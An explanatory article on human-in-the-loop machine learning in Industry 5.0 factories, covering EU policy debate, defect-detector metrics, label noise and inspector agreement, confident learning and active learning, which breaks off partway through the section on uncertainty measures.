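# Human-in-the-loop AI in Industry 5.0: how people supply data, detect poor training and interpret results

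## What Industry 5.0 is and what it asks people to do for AI

Industry 5.0 is the European Commission's name for manufacturing that is human-centric, sustainable and resilient as well as efficient. The Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, proposed it in 2021 as a direction for industrial policy and research. "Human-centric" means that a factory fits its technology to the needs of its workers instead of making workers adapt to each new machine. Much of this technology is machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples. A factory that uses it still needs people to supply and check the data, notice when a model is badly trained or has stopped working, and interpret its results. These three jobs are easiest to see in visual quality inspection, where a camera photographs every part and a model picks out the ones that look defective.

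### The Commission's vision and its critics

According to *From Industry 4.0 to Industry 6.0* (2025), a study of how management ideas spread, writers on LinkedIn and Medium were using the term "Industry 5.0" by the mid-2010s, and some researchers applied it in 2016 and 2017 to bionics, the bio-economy and closer work between people and machines. In July 2020 the European Commission's research directorate discussed the concept with research organisations and funding agencies in two online workshops. The Commission's policy paper that followed, *Industry 5.0* (2021), has three core elements. Human-centricity puts "the wellbeing of the industry worker at the centre of the production process". Sustainability covers recycling, energy use and emissions. Resilience is the ability to keep producing through a shock such as the Covid-19 pandemic. The paper's most concrete demands for AI are that workers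 take a close part in designing and introducing it, that they have a basic understanding of how it works, and that every worker can get an explanation of an algorithmic decision.

The term Industry 4.0 comes from Germany, where its promoters presented it at the Hannover trade fair in 2011. It refers to networked machines, sensors, data analysis and AI on the factory floor. The European Commission complained that over ten years Industry 4.0 had drifted from its original principles of social fairness and sustainability towards using digital technology for efficiency and flexibility. Industry 5.0 uses the same technology for a different purpose. Despite the number, the Commission did not present it as the next stage after Industry 4.0 or as a replacement. For example, a plant with an inspection camera would want to know under Industry 4.0 how many defects the camera finds per hour. Under Industry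 5.0, it would also want to know what work is left for the inspector and whether the inspector had any say in that.

Germany's Research Council Industrie 4.0 and Plattform Industrie 4.0 called the new term "neither necessary nor helpful" in a joint statement, acatech's *The fourth industrial revolution and „Industry 5.0″*. They argued that human-centricity had been a goal of Industrie 4.0 from the outset, and that a higher number falsely suggests the fourth industrial revolution is over. Harald Schöning of Software AG, a spokesperson for the council, added in acatech's *The fourth industrial revolution and the term "Industry 5.0"* (2024) that the term confuses and unsettles small and medium-sized companies. These bodies have an obvious stake in the older label, but the Commission's own history partly supports them, since it counts fairness among the original principles. Whether practice drifted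 from those principles is still disputed. *Editorial for the Research topic* (Mentzas, Hribernik, Stahre and colleagues, 2024), an introduction to a collection on human-centred AI, gives the Commission some support on this point, finding that the spread of AI under Industry 4.0 had brought no similar progress on human-centred systems.

A more serious problem is that Industry 5.0 describes rather few factories. *From Industry 4.0 to Industry 6.0* treats it as a management fashion with a powerful sponsor, increasingly visible in examples but not yet in wide use. Vyhmeister and Castañe's (2024) research review, *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI*, noted that factories were still struggling to meet Industry 4.0 standards. The Commission knew this in 2021, when it described European industry as ranging from advanced production lines to small businesses that kept client records in a paper rolodex.

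Five years later, much of the activity is still preparatory. The European Commission's *Industry 5.0* web page lists a community of more than 350 members, a prototype self-assessment tool shown in March 2026, and a first scoping of possible indicators, tried out in two industrial sectors. *Pilots*, the catalogue of the European project SEISMEC, lists 17 pilots in 14 countries. SEISMEC's *Workplace Innovation and Industry 5.0* (2026) reports that a sister project, BRIDGES 5.0, held its final conference only in October 2026. Without agreed indicators, nobody can say how many factories qualify. Industry 5.0 is best read as a policy aim, and details of what people do for AI have to come from engineering research.

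### How a defect detector is made and judged

A defect detector is a model that scores each part and flags those likely to be defective. Building one starts with labelled examples, which are photographs of parts, each with a label such as "good" or "defective". An inspector usually supplies the labels.

Engineers divide the examples into three sets. The model, in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, learns from the training set. A training program feeds in an image, compares the resulting score with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and to tune its settings. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate how well the detector will do on new parts. They keep the sets separate because a model can memorise its training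 images, and then do well on them but badly on tomorrow's production. If engineers choose the best of twenty versions by validation score, that score also tends to overstate how well the model will do on new parts, though by less.

Defects are often too scarce to set many aside for testing. In *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications*, Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues (2022) used a common workaround with images of the logos that Philips prints on its shavers. They split the images into ten parts with the same proportion of defects in each, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and rotated until every part had been used for testing.

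The detector gives each new part a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious parts. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a defect only if somebody has calibrated the model, that is, matched its scores to observed defect rates. The plant picks a threshold and flags every part that scores above it.

Take a plant that makes 10,000 plastic caps a day, of which 100 are defective. The figures are invented, but the part is real enough: Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023), in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, had images from Philips of the decorative caps that cover the centre of a shaving head, where the faults are flow lines and marks. Suppose the detector catches 90 of the 100 defects and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 good caps. A day's production then looks like this:

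| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective caps | 90 | 10 (escapes) | 100 |
| Good caps | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of defects that the detector catches: 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged parts that really are defective: 90 out of 288, or 31%. More than two flagged caps in three are fine. (Researchers often combine the two measures into one, the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.46.)

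Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here, although people tend to look at it first. The detector classifies 90 defective caps and 9,702 good ones correctly, for an accuracy of 97.9%. Passing every cap without inspection would give a higher accuracy, 99%, because 9,900 of the caps are good, but all 100 defective caps would ship.

The low precision is no sign of a bad detector. It follows from the rarity of defects. If *d* is the share of parts that are defective, *r* the recall and *f* the share of good parts wrongly flagged, then

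precision = *rd* / (*rd* + *f*(1 − *d*)).

If the plant improves its moulding until only 10 caps a day are defective but keeps the same settings, the detector will catch 9 defects and raise about 200 false alarms, so precision will fall to about 4%. Rožanec and colleagues made the related point in 2022 that as a process improves, there are fewer defects to train on and a tired inspector is more likely to let one through.

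Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose that with a lower threshold the model catches 97 defects but flags 6% of the good caps. Escapes drop from 10 to 3 and false alarms rise from 198 to 594, which is about 57 extra false alarms for each extra defect caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how an escaped cap affects the customer, which the model can't infer from photographs.

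To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the chance that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one. The best logo model in the 2022 study reached 0.98. It ranked parts well, but this figure does not show how many false alarms an inspector would face each day.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

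Somebody has to deal with the 288 flagged caps, and a plant can arrange this in several ways. The usual terms for these arrangements come from guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page names three approaches to oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

With a human in the loop, a person can intervene "in every decision cycle of the system", a phrase quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Manufacturing researchers use the term more broadly, for any arrangement in which training or running the system requires a person's input or decision. An inspector who labels images for next month's model is therefore also in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example,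 the detector ejects caps on its own, and a supervisor who sees the reject rate jump stops the line. A human in command has authority over the whole system and decides whether to use it for this product, when to overrule it and when to withdraw it. In a plant, that would normally be a quality manager.

The expert group accepted that a person in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, and the cap plant shows why. Looking at all 10,000 caps for three seconds each would take more than eight hours, which amounts to inspecting by hand. Looking at only the 288 flagged caps takes about a quarter of an hour. However, the 10 escapes are among the 9,712 caps that the detector passed, so a reviewer who checks only flagged caps can correct false alarms but never sees the escapes.

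Vyhmeister and Castañe add that oversight alone does not address dependence on an algorithm or overconfidence in it. The guidelines were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act has since made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

### From first images to new labels

In a 2022 paper, Rožanec and colleagues proposed building the software of an Industry 5.0 factory from separate modules. A forecasting module makes predictions, such as how many orders will arrive next month or whether a logo is misprinted. An explanation module gives the reasons for a prediction in terms suited to the user, without exposing confidential data. A decision module recommends what to do, and a simulation module generates synthetic data and what-if scenarios. An active-learning module selects the examples that a person should label next. A feedback module collects the answers, along with users' views of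 the predictions, explanations and recommendations. Another module predicts where a worker is about to move so that a mobile robot can slow down or stop. A layer of security rules covers the whole system.

People and models exchange information mainly through two of these modules. People teach the model through active learning and learn from it through explanations. The team tried the plan on demand forecasting, logo inspection and robot safety, but built the components separately and put none of them into production.

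STAR, an EU-funded research project with Philips and the Portuguese car-parts maker Iber-Oleff as industrial partners, made the scheme more specific. In their 2023 paper, Rožanec and colleagues arranged the pieces into a loop for visual inspection. For the caps, the loop works as follows.

1. Inspectors label a first set of photographs. This is the data job, and everything later depends on it. The same images can also train a generative model, which produces synthetic pictures of caps.
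2. Engineers train the detector and debug it with the help of explanations, such as heatmaps that show which regions of an image influenced the score. If the hot region lies on the tray beneath the cap and not on the flow line, something has gone wrong, and they correct the data or the model and train again. Here people do the second job, finding a badly trained model. A domain expert, someone who knows the product but need not know machine learning, is well placed to say what the heatmap ought to show.
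3. The detector goes to work on the line. When the score is clear enough either way, it classifies the cap as good or defective and no person is involved.
4. Caps with uncertain scores go to an inspector, together with a hint about where the defect may be. The hint can come from an explanation of the detector's score or from a second model that works without labelled defects. The inspector weighs the hint against the cap and decides, which is the job of interpretation. Synthetic images mixed into the queue test whether the inspector is still paying attention, and a separate model looks for signs of fatigue.
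5. Active learning picks out the images, real or synthetic, whose labels promise to improve the detector most. An inspector labels them, they join the training set, and the next version of the detector starts from there.

Step 3 differs from the simple cap plant, where every flagged cap went to a person. The STAR loop in effect has two thresholds, and a person reviews only the caps that score between them. Caps above the upper threshold are scrapped without review, which saves work but discards some good caps. Defective caps that the detector confidently passes still do not go to manual review, so a plant needs another check to notice that a model has stopped working, such as having an inspector examine a daily sample of passed caps.

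The loop is a proposal, and the evidence covers only parts of it. The STAR researchers confirmed that active learning can reduce labelling, though the reduction varied with the images, the product and the selection method. They also saw people label less accurately as a session went on. They did not measure the gain to a working plant, which they listed as future work.

### Why these jobs went to people

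The researchers justified the division of labour with a table of human and machine strengths, which they adapted from earlier publications and added their own observations to. The table is based on considered judgement rather than measurement. They assigned speed, endurance, consistency and the processing of large amounts of data to machines, and interpretation, intuition, empathy and teamwork to people. This split more or less leads to the loop, in which the machine inspects 10,000 caps and a person checks the doubtful ones.

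Some of the entries have aged quickly.

| Entry in the 2023 table | People | Machines | How it stands now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process different kinds of data in parallel | yes | no | Weakened: current models take in images, text and sound together |
| Interpretation | yes | no | Weakened: language models can discuss an image or a machine log, though not always correctly |
| Limited to certain scope and goals | no | yes | Weakened: general-purpose models switch between tasks without retraining |
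| Creativity | yes | partly | Weakened: generative models now do much more than in 2023 |
| Prone to biases and errors | yes | no | Doubtful even in 2023: a model trained on wrong labels reproduces them |
| Affected by fatigue and distraction | yes | no | Still holds |
| Prone to fraud and adversarial attacks | partly | yes | Still holds |

The change has reached factories. Mentzas and colleagues describe a tool that Freire and others built on a large language model. It answers operators' questions and helps them analyse problems on the production line. The 2023 table lists that kind of work as human.

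The last row is based on STAR's tests on images of a baby's soother. An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image to fool the model. The detectors were 93% to 98% accurate before the attacks, and three of the four attacks reduced their accuracy to below 30%.

People keep these jobs partly because machines are worse at them, a reason that weakens with each new model. Two other reasons depend less on the state of the technology. The first is that people have to set the standards. A label on a cap records a decision about what the plant and its customer will accept, and a model can apply that decision only after somebody has settled how faint a flow line must be for the cap to count as good. The second is responsibility. In their 2022 work on demand forecasting, Rožanec and colleagues held that planners answer for their decisions whatever the forecast was, and the same reasoning applies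 to whoever releases a batch of caps. But in experiments that the 2023 paper reviews, people tended to shift responsibility onto the machine.

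## How factory data become biased or mislabelled, and how people correct them

A defect detector learns from labelled photographs. The photographs may leave out a machine or a type of defect, and the labels may repeat an inspector's mistakes. Training fits the model to whatever data it gets, so somebody who knows the plant has to notice these problems.

### Where the data go wrong

The most common complaint about factory data is that they contain too few examples of defects, and this shortage is worst in well-run plants. At a defect rate of 1%, a thousand random photographs contain about ten defective caps, and perhaps only three or four of those show flow lines. In *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*, Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023) warn that a model trained on such unbalanced data can miss most faults. Their paper also describes 22 illustrative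 cases of AI failures in factories and supply chains. The cases are short, mostly anonymous and rarely include figures, so they are better evidence of how errors arise than of how common they are.

A dataset can also be large but come from too few sources. Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, dismantled two used car gearboxes, photographed the gear teeth and similar surfaces, and labelled 15,588 small images as OK or not OK. When they split the images randomly into training and test sets, every fully trained model had an average F1 score above 96%. When they tested on a category of component missing from the training set, such as synchroniser rings, average scores fell to between 63% and 71%. A plant that tests its detector only on random images from one machine or supplier therefore learns little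 about how the detector will perform on others.

An average can hide this kind of gap unless people also count errors by product variant. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection cell for extractor hoods whose defect detector was about 85% accurate. The paper reports that most of the remaining errors were false alarms on one variant, the white hoods. Glare could explain that, or too few white hoods in the training set.

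Some records were never made, and others have since become useless. In one of Brintrup's cases, a powder metallurgy company wanted to predict the dimensions of car parts from its process settings. It made parts in batches of 1,000 and measured five at each step, but it could not track individual parts, so it measured a different five each time. Labelling therefore could not connect a setting to the part it produced.

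Faulty sensors also cause errors, but even a working sensor can mislead. A train manufacturer planned to predict engine wear from metal particles in the oil. The particle count should have risen with wear, but it sometimes fell. A member of the data team followed the train in operation and found that the engine leaked oil and people were topping it up along the route. The readings were accurate for the oil but almost useless for measuring engine wear.

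The hardest errors to see are past decisions recorded as facts. An engineering company asked operators to record why production had stopped, using an interface at each workstation. The operators almost never chose "operator error". They found the form time-consuming and said that they often picked "random stoppage" by default. A model trained on these entries would learn which button operators press rather than why production stopped, and Brintrup and colleagues point out that the company might have bought extra tools to solve the wrong problem. Automated decisions can cause similar errors. In the STAR loop, the detector scraps caps with very high scores without review. If the plant later adds those caps to the training set as "defective", it will train the detector to treat any false alarms among them as real defects.

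Finally, inspectors disagree, sometimes for good reason. Jabir (2026), writing in the trade magazine Quality Digest, describes a plant that makes about 20,000 parts a day and has to find defects in wood, which varies naturally. Many of the defects were subtle and open to interpretation. Two careful inspectors may disagree about whether a knot is a fault or acceptable grain.

### Poor detection and unfair treatment

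People use the word "bias" for two different problems. *AI Trustworthiness in Manufacturing* (Ahangar, Farhat and Sivanathan, 2025), for example, lists unfair allocation of resources and the exclusion of some workers alongside decisions that are simply poor. Statistical bias means the data differ systematically from the data the model will process in use, so a detector misses defects or raises false alarms. Unfairness means a system treats particular workers or suppliers worse without good reason.

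A detector trained only on caps from the day shift is statistically biased, but it treats no one unfairly unless the plant uses its reject rate to judge the night shift. A system can also be unfair even if it looks accurate. In another of Brintrup's cases, a manufacturer introduced cameras to check that workers followed the right steps in manual jobs. The training data came from men, whose body shape and size differ on average from women's, and the system frequently flagged women's correct work as wrong. In a hypothetical workforce of 95 men and 5 women, a system that misjudged 1% of men's jobs and 40% of women's would still have an overall accuracy of about 97%.

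Suppliers can suffer in the same way. One company used goods-receipt data to predict when orders would arrive, and its system marked items due on Fridays as three days late. The goods had arrived on time, but the warehouse had fewer staff on Fridays and often did not log deliveries until Monday. Another company, whose products last 20 to 25 years, rated suppliers from a business database that was only five years old. Older records were in individual spreadsheets, some in filing systems whose owners had retired, so the ratings favoured newer suppliers.

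Entering the correct arrival dates fixes the Friday problem. A composites producer had a problem that is harder to fix, because every entry in its data may have been accurate. The company wanted to evaluate workers' performance and removed gender from the data because it employed far fewer women than men. However, the data still included workers' shifts, and women there tended to prefer day shifts because of caring responsibilities, so the model could still infer gender from the shift. Better records won't solve this, so managers have to decide which differences between workers the evaluation may count and then compare its results for men and women. They can't make that comparison if they have deleted gender everywhere. Comparing error rates by group requires no knowledge of machine learning, although Brintrup and colleagues leave open how workers without AI skills should check for bias in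 general.

### How a small labelling error spoils half the defect labels

Label noise does the most damage to the rarest label. In the earlier example, 100 of the plant's 10,000 caps are defective. If inspectors label every cap by hand, catching 95% of the defects and wrongly rejecting 1% of the good caps, they label 95 defective caps and 99 good ones as defective, so just over half of the defect labels are wrong.

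| | Labelled "defective" | Labelled "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective caps | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good caps | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

About 1% of the 10,000 labels (104) are wrong. But 99 of those errors are among the 194 "defective" labels, so 51% of the examples meant to teach the model what a defect looks like are good caps. The precision formula applies to inspectors too. If the plant improves until only 10 caps in 10,000 are defective, about 100 of its 109 "defective" labels will be wrong.

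The same labels also make test results misleading. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 defective caps, but these would include only 95 of the 194 caps that the inspectors labelled defective, so its measured recall would be 49%. An engineer would probably reject it, or adjust it until it reproduced the inspectors' mistakes.

Wrong labels tend to cluster on borderline parts, because people make more mistakes when they are less confident, according to an argument by Du and Ling that Brintrup and colleagues cite. This makes the errors easier to find, since a plant knows where to look, but correct labels also matter most for training the detector on those parts.

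### Measuring whether inspectors agree

A plant seldom knows the true state of every cap, so it cannot draw up the table above. It can have two inspectors label the same parts separately and compare. Suppose they label 200 parts, with this result:

| | Inspector B: defective | Inspector B: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A: defective | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Inspector A: good | 10 | 160 | 170 |
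| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of 200 parts, or 90%. Much of that agreement would occur by luck, because both call most parts good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Each inspector calls 15% of parts defective and 85% good. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would both say "defective" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of parts and both say "good" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%. Expected agreement is therefore 74.5%, and

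κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, the inspectors agreed on half of the 40 parts that at least one of them called defective.

Kappa depends heavily on how common defects are. If the inspectors agreed on 2 defects and 178 good parts and disagreed on the other 20, again split evenly, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would drop to about 0.11. Kappas from two plants with different defect rates are therefore not directly comparable. A high kappa also doesn't prove that labels are right, since two inspectors trained by the same person may share the same mistake.

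### Agreeing on what counts as a defect

When inspectors disagree about a label, the cause is often a vague standard, and telling them to concentrate will not make it clearer. A plant can clarify the standard before it labels thousands of images.

1. Quality engineers and inspectors write a defect catalogue. Bauer and colleagues had a compact one for their gearbox images. Small, sporadic pits and light scratches were OK, larger ones were not, and neither were notches, corrosion or surfaces clearly worn by grinding. Stains from cleaning and small oil residues were OK.
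2. They add boundary samples, which are real parts or photographs that only just pass or only just fail. "Larger" pitting means little until somebody can hold the part in question beside an example.
3. Two inspectors label a trial batch separately, without seeing each other's answers.
4. An adjudicator, usually a senior quality engineer, decides the disputed parts and writes down why. If the reason is new, it goes into the catalogue, perhaps with another boundary sample.
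5. The inspectors repeat the trial with fresh parts until the remaining disputes are few or plainly unavoidable. Then they label the main set.

Workers also need rules for marking where a defect is. *Inspector Gadget* (2020), which presents a labelling system for industrial images, notes that workers may draw different boxes around the same defect. A catalogue can specify whether to draw one box around a broken scratch or a separate box around each piece.

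Double labelling of the whole set requires a second inspection of every part, but it corrects most of the labelling errors in the cap example. If two inspectors have the error rates given earlier and err independently, they will both call about 90 defective caps and 1 good cap "defective". They will disagree on about 206 caps, and the adjudicator has to look only at those. Sending only the 194 caps labelled "defective" to a second inspector takes less work. That removes nearly all the false "defective" labels but leaves 5 defective caps among the "good". Both calculations overstate the benefit, because a cap that confuses one inspector will often confuse the other.

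With more labellers, a majority vote can replace the adjudicator. In a study that Brintrup and colleagues describe, paid online workers read sentences and judged whether they showed that one company supplied another. The workers frequently disagreed, so the researchers assigned more expert labellers to the more complex sentences and took a majority vote. A vote works when most labellers are usually right, so it can't correct labels from online workers who don't know which shavers Philips will ship.

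Showing an example during labelling also helps. In the 2022 shaver-logo work, Rožanec and colleagues gave people one of three hints about possible defects: a heatmap from the detector, a map from an anomaly-detection model, or the most similar labelled image. The similar image, in effect a boundary sample chosen for each part, worked best. Labelling took 30% longer, but the precision of the labels tripled, their F1 score doubled, and missed defects fell by more than 80%. Only a few people took part, and the researchers reported the gains as multiples without the starting values. However, because precision cannot exceed 100%, it must have been at most a third before it tripled. This means at least two out of three "defective" labels were wrong at first, a worse rate than in the invented cap plant.

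### Labellers get tired

People can lose concentration while labelling even when they have a good catalogue. Rožanec and colleagues attributed the fall in accuracy during STAR's labelling experiments to fatigue, which is plausible, but boredom would produce the same decline. Their 2023 overview of the project gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the fall, so a plant can't use it to decide how long a session should last. The team could also predict how well someone would label later, but only by including images with known answers, such as synthetic ones.

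More detailed evidence comes from outside factories. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row at the start, and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the sixth or seventh batch. For two of the three, runs of five or more identical labels became more common from the fifth batch on, in the same batches in which kappa fell most steeply. They seem to have begun labelling without paying much attention. However, three people is a very small sample, and run length would be a poor warning sign on the cap line, where an alert inspector correctly says "good" about a hundred times in a row.

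*When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026) used a check that would transfer more easily, repeating 12 images to see whether people gave the same answer twice. The study had 29 people mark flaws in 600 AI-generated images, in four batches with breaks in between, which took each of them about ten hours. The repeats added 2% to the work. Repeats can reveal an inspector who has tired or never had a clear standard, such as one who accepts a photograph of a cap in the morning and rejects it after lunch, but they can't show whether an answer is right.

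In 2022, Rožanec and colleagues proposed mixing synthetic images into the image stream when defects are scarce, so that inspectors see defects often enough to stay attentive. This seems sensible for labelling sessions, but inspectors who get used to frequent defects may start to see them in good parts.

### Using a model to find wrong labels

Rechecking 10,000 labels by hand is tedious, and a model can narrow the search. Confident learning is a family of methods that compares each label with the prediction of a model that has not trained on that example. The usual procedure goes like this:

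1. Engineers train and score by the same rotation that the shaver-logo study used for testing, until every image has a score.
2. For each label, they calculate the average probability that the model gives to that label. Suppose the images labelled "defective" get an average defect probability of 0.80.
3. They list the images that carry another label but exceed this average. An image labelled "good" with a defect probability of 0.93 goes on the list.
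4. A domain expert examines the listed images and corrects the labels that are wrong.
5. The engineers retrain and repeat the process until the expert finds nothing more to change.

Bauer and colleagues used a simpler variant on their gearbox images. They checked every image where the prediction contradicted the label, corrected accidental mistakes, and retrained the model. The number of contradictions fell from 1,161 to 543, then 422 and finally 390. They then reviewed borderline cases, meaning all 635 images on which the model's confidence was below 0.75, whether or not its prediction matched the label. They changed 106 of those labels, or one in six. The dataset had written labelling criteria and the team had discussed edge cases, so a factory that labels in a hurry would probably find more labels to change.

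The falling count of contradictions may not mean that the labels have improved. Reviewers who see only images where the model's prediction differs from the label will tend to change labels to match the model, and its score will then rise even if some of the changes were mistakes. A plant can guard against this by hiding the model's predictions from reviewers and including images where the prediction matches the label.

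A more basic limit is that confident learning can't find errors that all the inspectors share. If every inspector passes faint flow lines, the model learns to pass them too, so the label and prediction match and the image never reaches the list. Confident learning only finds slips in applying a standard, so the catalogue that sets the standard has to come first.

### Collecting what is missing and recording where it came from

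When a dataset has too few examples of a defect, people have to collect more. In *Inspector Gadget*, workers label randomly chosen images until they have found enough defective ones, and tens were enough in its experiments. Finding 30 takes about 3,000 images at a defect rate of 1%, but about 300,000 if the defect affects one cap in 10,000.

Targeted collection is quicker. Engineers count their images by machine, shift, supplier and product variant, then photograph whatever is missing. They can also collect defects from customer returns, the rework bench or the first parts after a tool change, or damage parts on purpose. An algorithm can also choose which of the collected images a person should label. A set collected this way has a different mix of parts from the production line, which changes test results. The cap detector's precision is 31% on the line but would be 98% on a test set that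 is half defects. A plant therefore needs a separate random sample to estimate how many false alarms its inspectors will face.

If engineers can't get more images of defects, they can repeat the rare ones during training, drop some of the common ones, or set a higher penalty for a missed defect than for a false alarm. They can also generate synthetic defects. In 2022, Rožanec and colleagues used these to classify the shaver logos almost perfectly. But synthetic images resemble the examples people supplied, so they do little to help a detector recognise a different kind of fault.

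All of this depends on records of where each example came from, which researchers call provenance. Bauer and colleagues could test their models on an unfamiliar type of component only because they had recorded which component each image showed. Without those records, they could have reported only the 97% figure. A web standard called PROV-O divides provenance into entities (such as a photograph), activities (the session in which it was labelled) and agents (the inspector who labelled it). A plant would also record the machine, shift, supplier, camera settings and version of the defect catalogue. If it later finds that a lamp was failing in March, or that one labeller misunderstood a rule, it can pull out only the affected images.

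Provenance matters even more when the data come from another company. Brintrup and colleagues also describe a food manufacturer that built a system to identify allergens in its products, using information other manufacturers provided about their ingredients. If a supplier failed to report an allergen, the packet could lack a warning. The researchers say most work on provenance in such settings is still conceptual.

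Recording who gave each label can discourage honest labelling, a risk that engineers may overlook. Inspectors who expect a manager to count their mistakes have little reason to admit doubt, just as the operators in the stoppage case had little reason to enter "operator error". To get honest labels, factories should keep this record separate from performance reviews and let inspectors answer "can't tell".

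### Feedback on robot demonstrations

Some training data are recordings of a robot's movements as a person steers it remotely (teleoperation) to demonstrate a task. A recording can be poor even if the task succeeded, for example because the robot moved jerkily or stretched its arms to their limits. People usually discover these flaws days later, while sorting the data.

*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Siemens that gives operators feedback after each attempt. A model that handles both images and text estimates which step of the task the robot has reached from a camera frame every 2.5 seconds. The system separately uses the robot's movement data to measure jerkiness, stalling, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and commands near the limits of the robot's range. It matches the step estimates and movement measurements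 by time, scores the attempt from 0 to 10, and uses a language model to write advice, such as grasping an object at its far edge so that the other hand has room to take it.

The researchers first tried the system on 100 recorded attempts, of which experts judged 28 to be failures. It flagged 26 attempts, 24 of them correctly, and missed 4 failures, mostly where something blocked the camera's view or progress was hard to see. An expert needed about 15 seconds to review an attempt. The system took 43 seconds after the attempt ended, or about 20 if it began its analysis while the robot was still moving, but it doesn't require an expert to stand by.

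They then observed three novices. On the harder comparison, passing an object from one robot hand to the other and dropping it in a bin, the averages over 30 attempts were:

| | Feedback | Quality score | Major errors | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | no | 8.2 | 2.0 | 67% | 45 s |
| Operator 2 | no | 5.6 | 2.9 | 53% | 72 s |
| Operator 3 | yes | 9.4 | 1.4 | 87% | 51 s |

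The operator with feedback did best on every measure except speed. Narayanan and colleagues present this as a pilot, and it is weak evidence. The quality scores of the two operators without feedback differed by more than those of Operators 3 and 1, so individual skill may explain the result. The system that gave the advice also produced the quality scores and error counts, and anyone coached towards a score would be expected to raise it. The researchers have yet to test whether robots trained on the better-scoring demonstrations work better. Quick feedback is still a sound idea, and it applies to labelling too, because a person who hears about a mistake within a minute can avoid repeating it in the next hundred examples.

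### What people cannot fix

Inspectors cannot label a defect that has never occurred, and its absence from the data is weak evidence that it won't occur. If 10,000 caps contain no cracks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level, or three cracked caps a day at this plant. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of parts examined. Experienced workers can sometimes predict a defect from a similar product or an older machine, and the plant can then produce some examples. But a new resin or a supplier's undisclosed change may cause a defect that nobody has thought of.

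Anomaly detection offers partial protection because it learns what normal parts look like and flags whatever differs. But Rožanec and colleagues note that models trained without labels detect fewer defects than models trained with them. Bauer and colleagues also note that a single model has much more difficulty with several types of part than with one. A person must still decide whether an unfamiliar mark is a defect.

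People can't fill some other gaps either. An inspector can't label an internal crack from a photograph of the surface, or recover the settings used to make a part if the plant never tracked it. And if the customer has no fixed view of how much grain is too much in a piece of wood, the adjudicator's ruling makes the labels consistent but not correct.

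## Choosing which examples a person should label

Inspectors at a plant that photographs 10,000 caps a day cannot label every image carefully. Most of the labels would add little anyway, because one more clean cap looks like thousands already in the training set. Active learning selects the images that should improve the model most, and the inspectors label those. It makes sense when unlabelled images are plentiful and labels are expensive.

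### The procedure

1. Inspectors label a small starting set, perhaps 300 images, that includes every known type of defect. Engineers train a first model on it.
2. The model scores the pool, which is all the images that nobody has labelled yet.
3. A selection rule ranks the pool and picks a batch of, say, 50 images.
4. Inspectors label the batch.
5. Engineers add it to the training set and retrain the model.
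6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 until a stopping rule tells them to finish.

This is the pool-based version. In the stream-based version, images arrive one at a time and the algorithm immediately selects each one for labeling or skips it, which suits a production line that doesn't store every photograph.

### Measuring uncertainty

Most selection rules look for images that the model is unsure about. Let *p*₁ be the highest probability that the model gives to any class for an image, and *p*₂ the second highest. The usual measures are:

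- least confidence = 1 − *p*₁
- margin = *p*₁ − *p*₂
- entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, summed over all the classes

A high value means uncertainty for least confidence and entropy, and a low value does for margin. For three caps that can only be good or defective, the results are:

| Defect probability | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
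| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

All three measures rank the 0.50 cap first, then the 0.90 cap, then the 0.02 cap. With two classes, the measures always give the same order because each depends only on how far the defect probability is from 0.5.

With more than two classes, margin, least confidence and entropy can select different examples. Suppose a model gives one shaver logo probabilities of 0.50 for a good print, 0.48 for a double print and 0.02 for an interrupted print, and another logo 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Margin selects the first logo, whose top two classes are nearly tied (a gap of 0.02, against 0.15 for the second). Least confidence (0.55 against 0.50) and entropy (1.54 against 1.12) select the second, whose probabilities are spread more evenly across the three classes.

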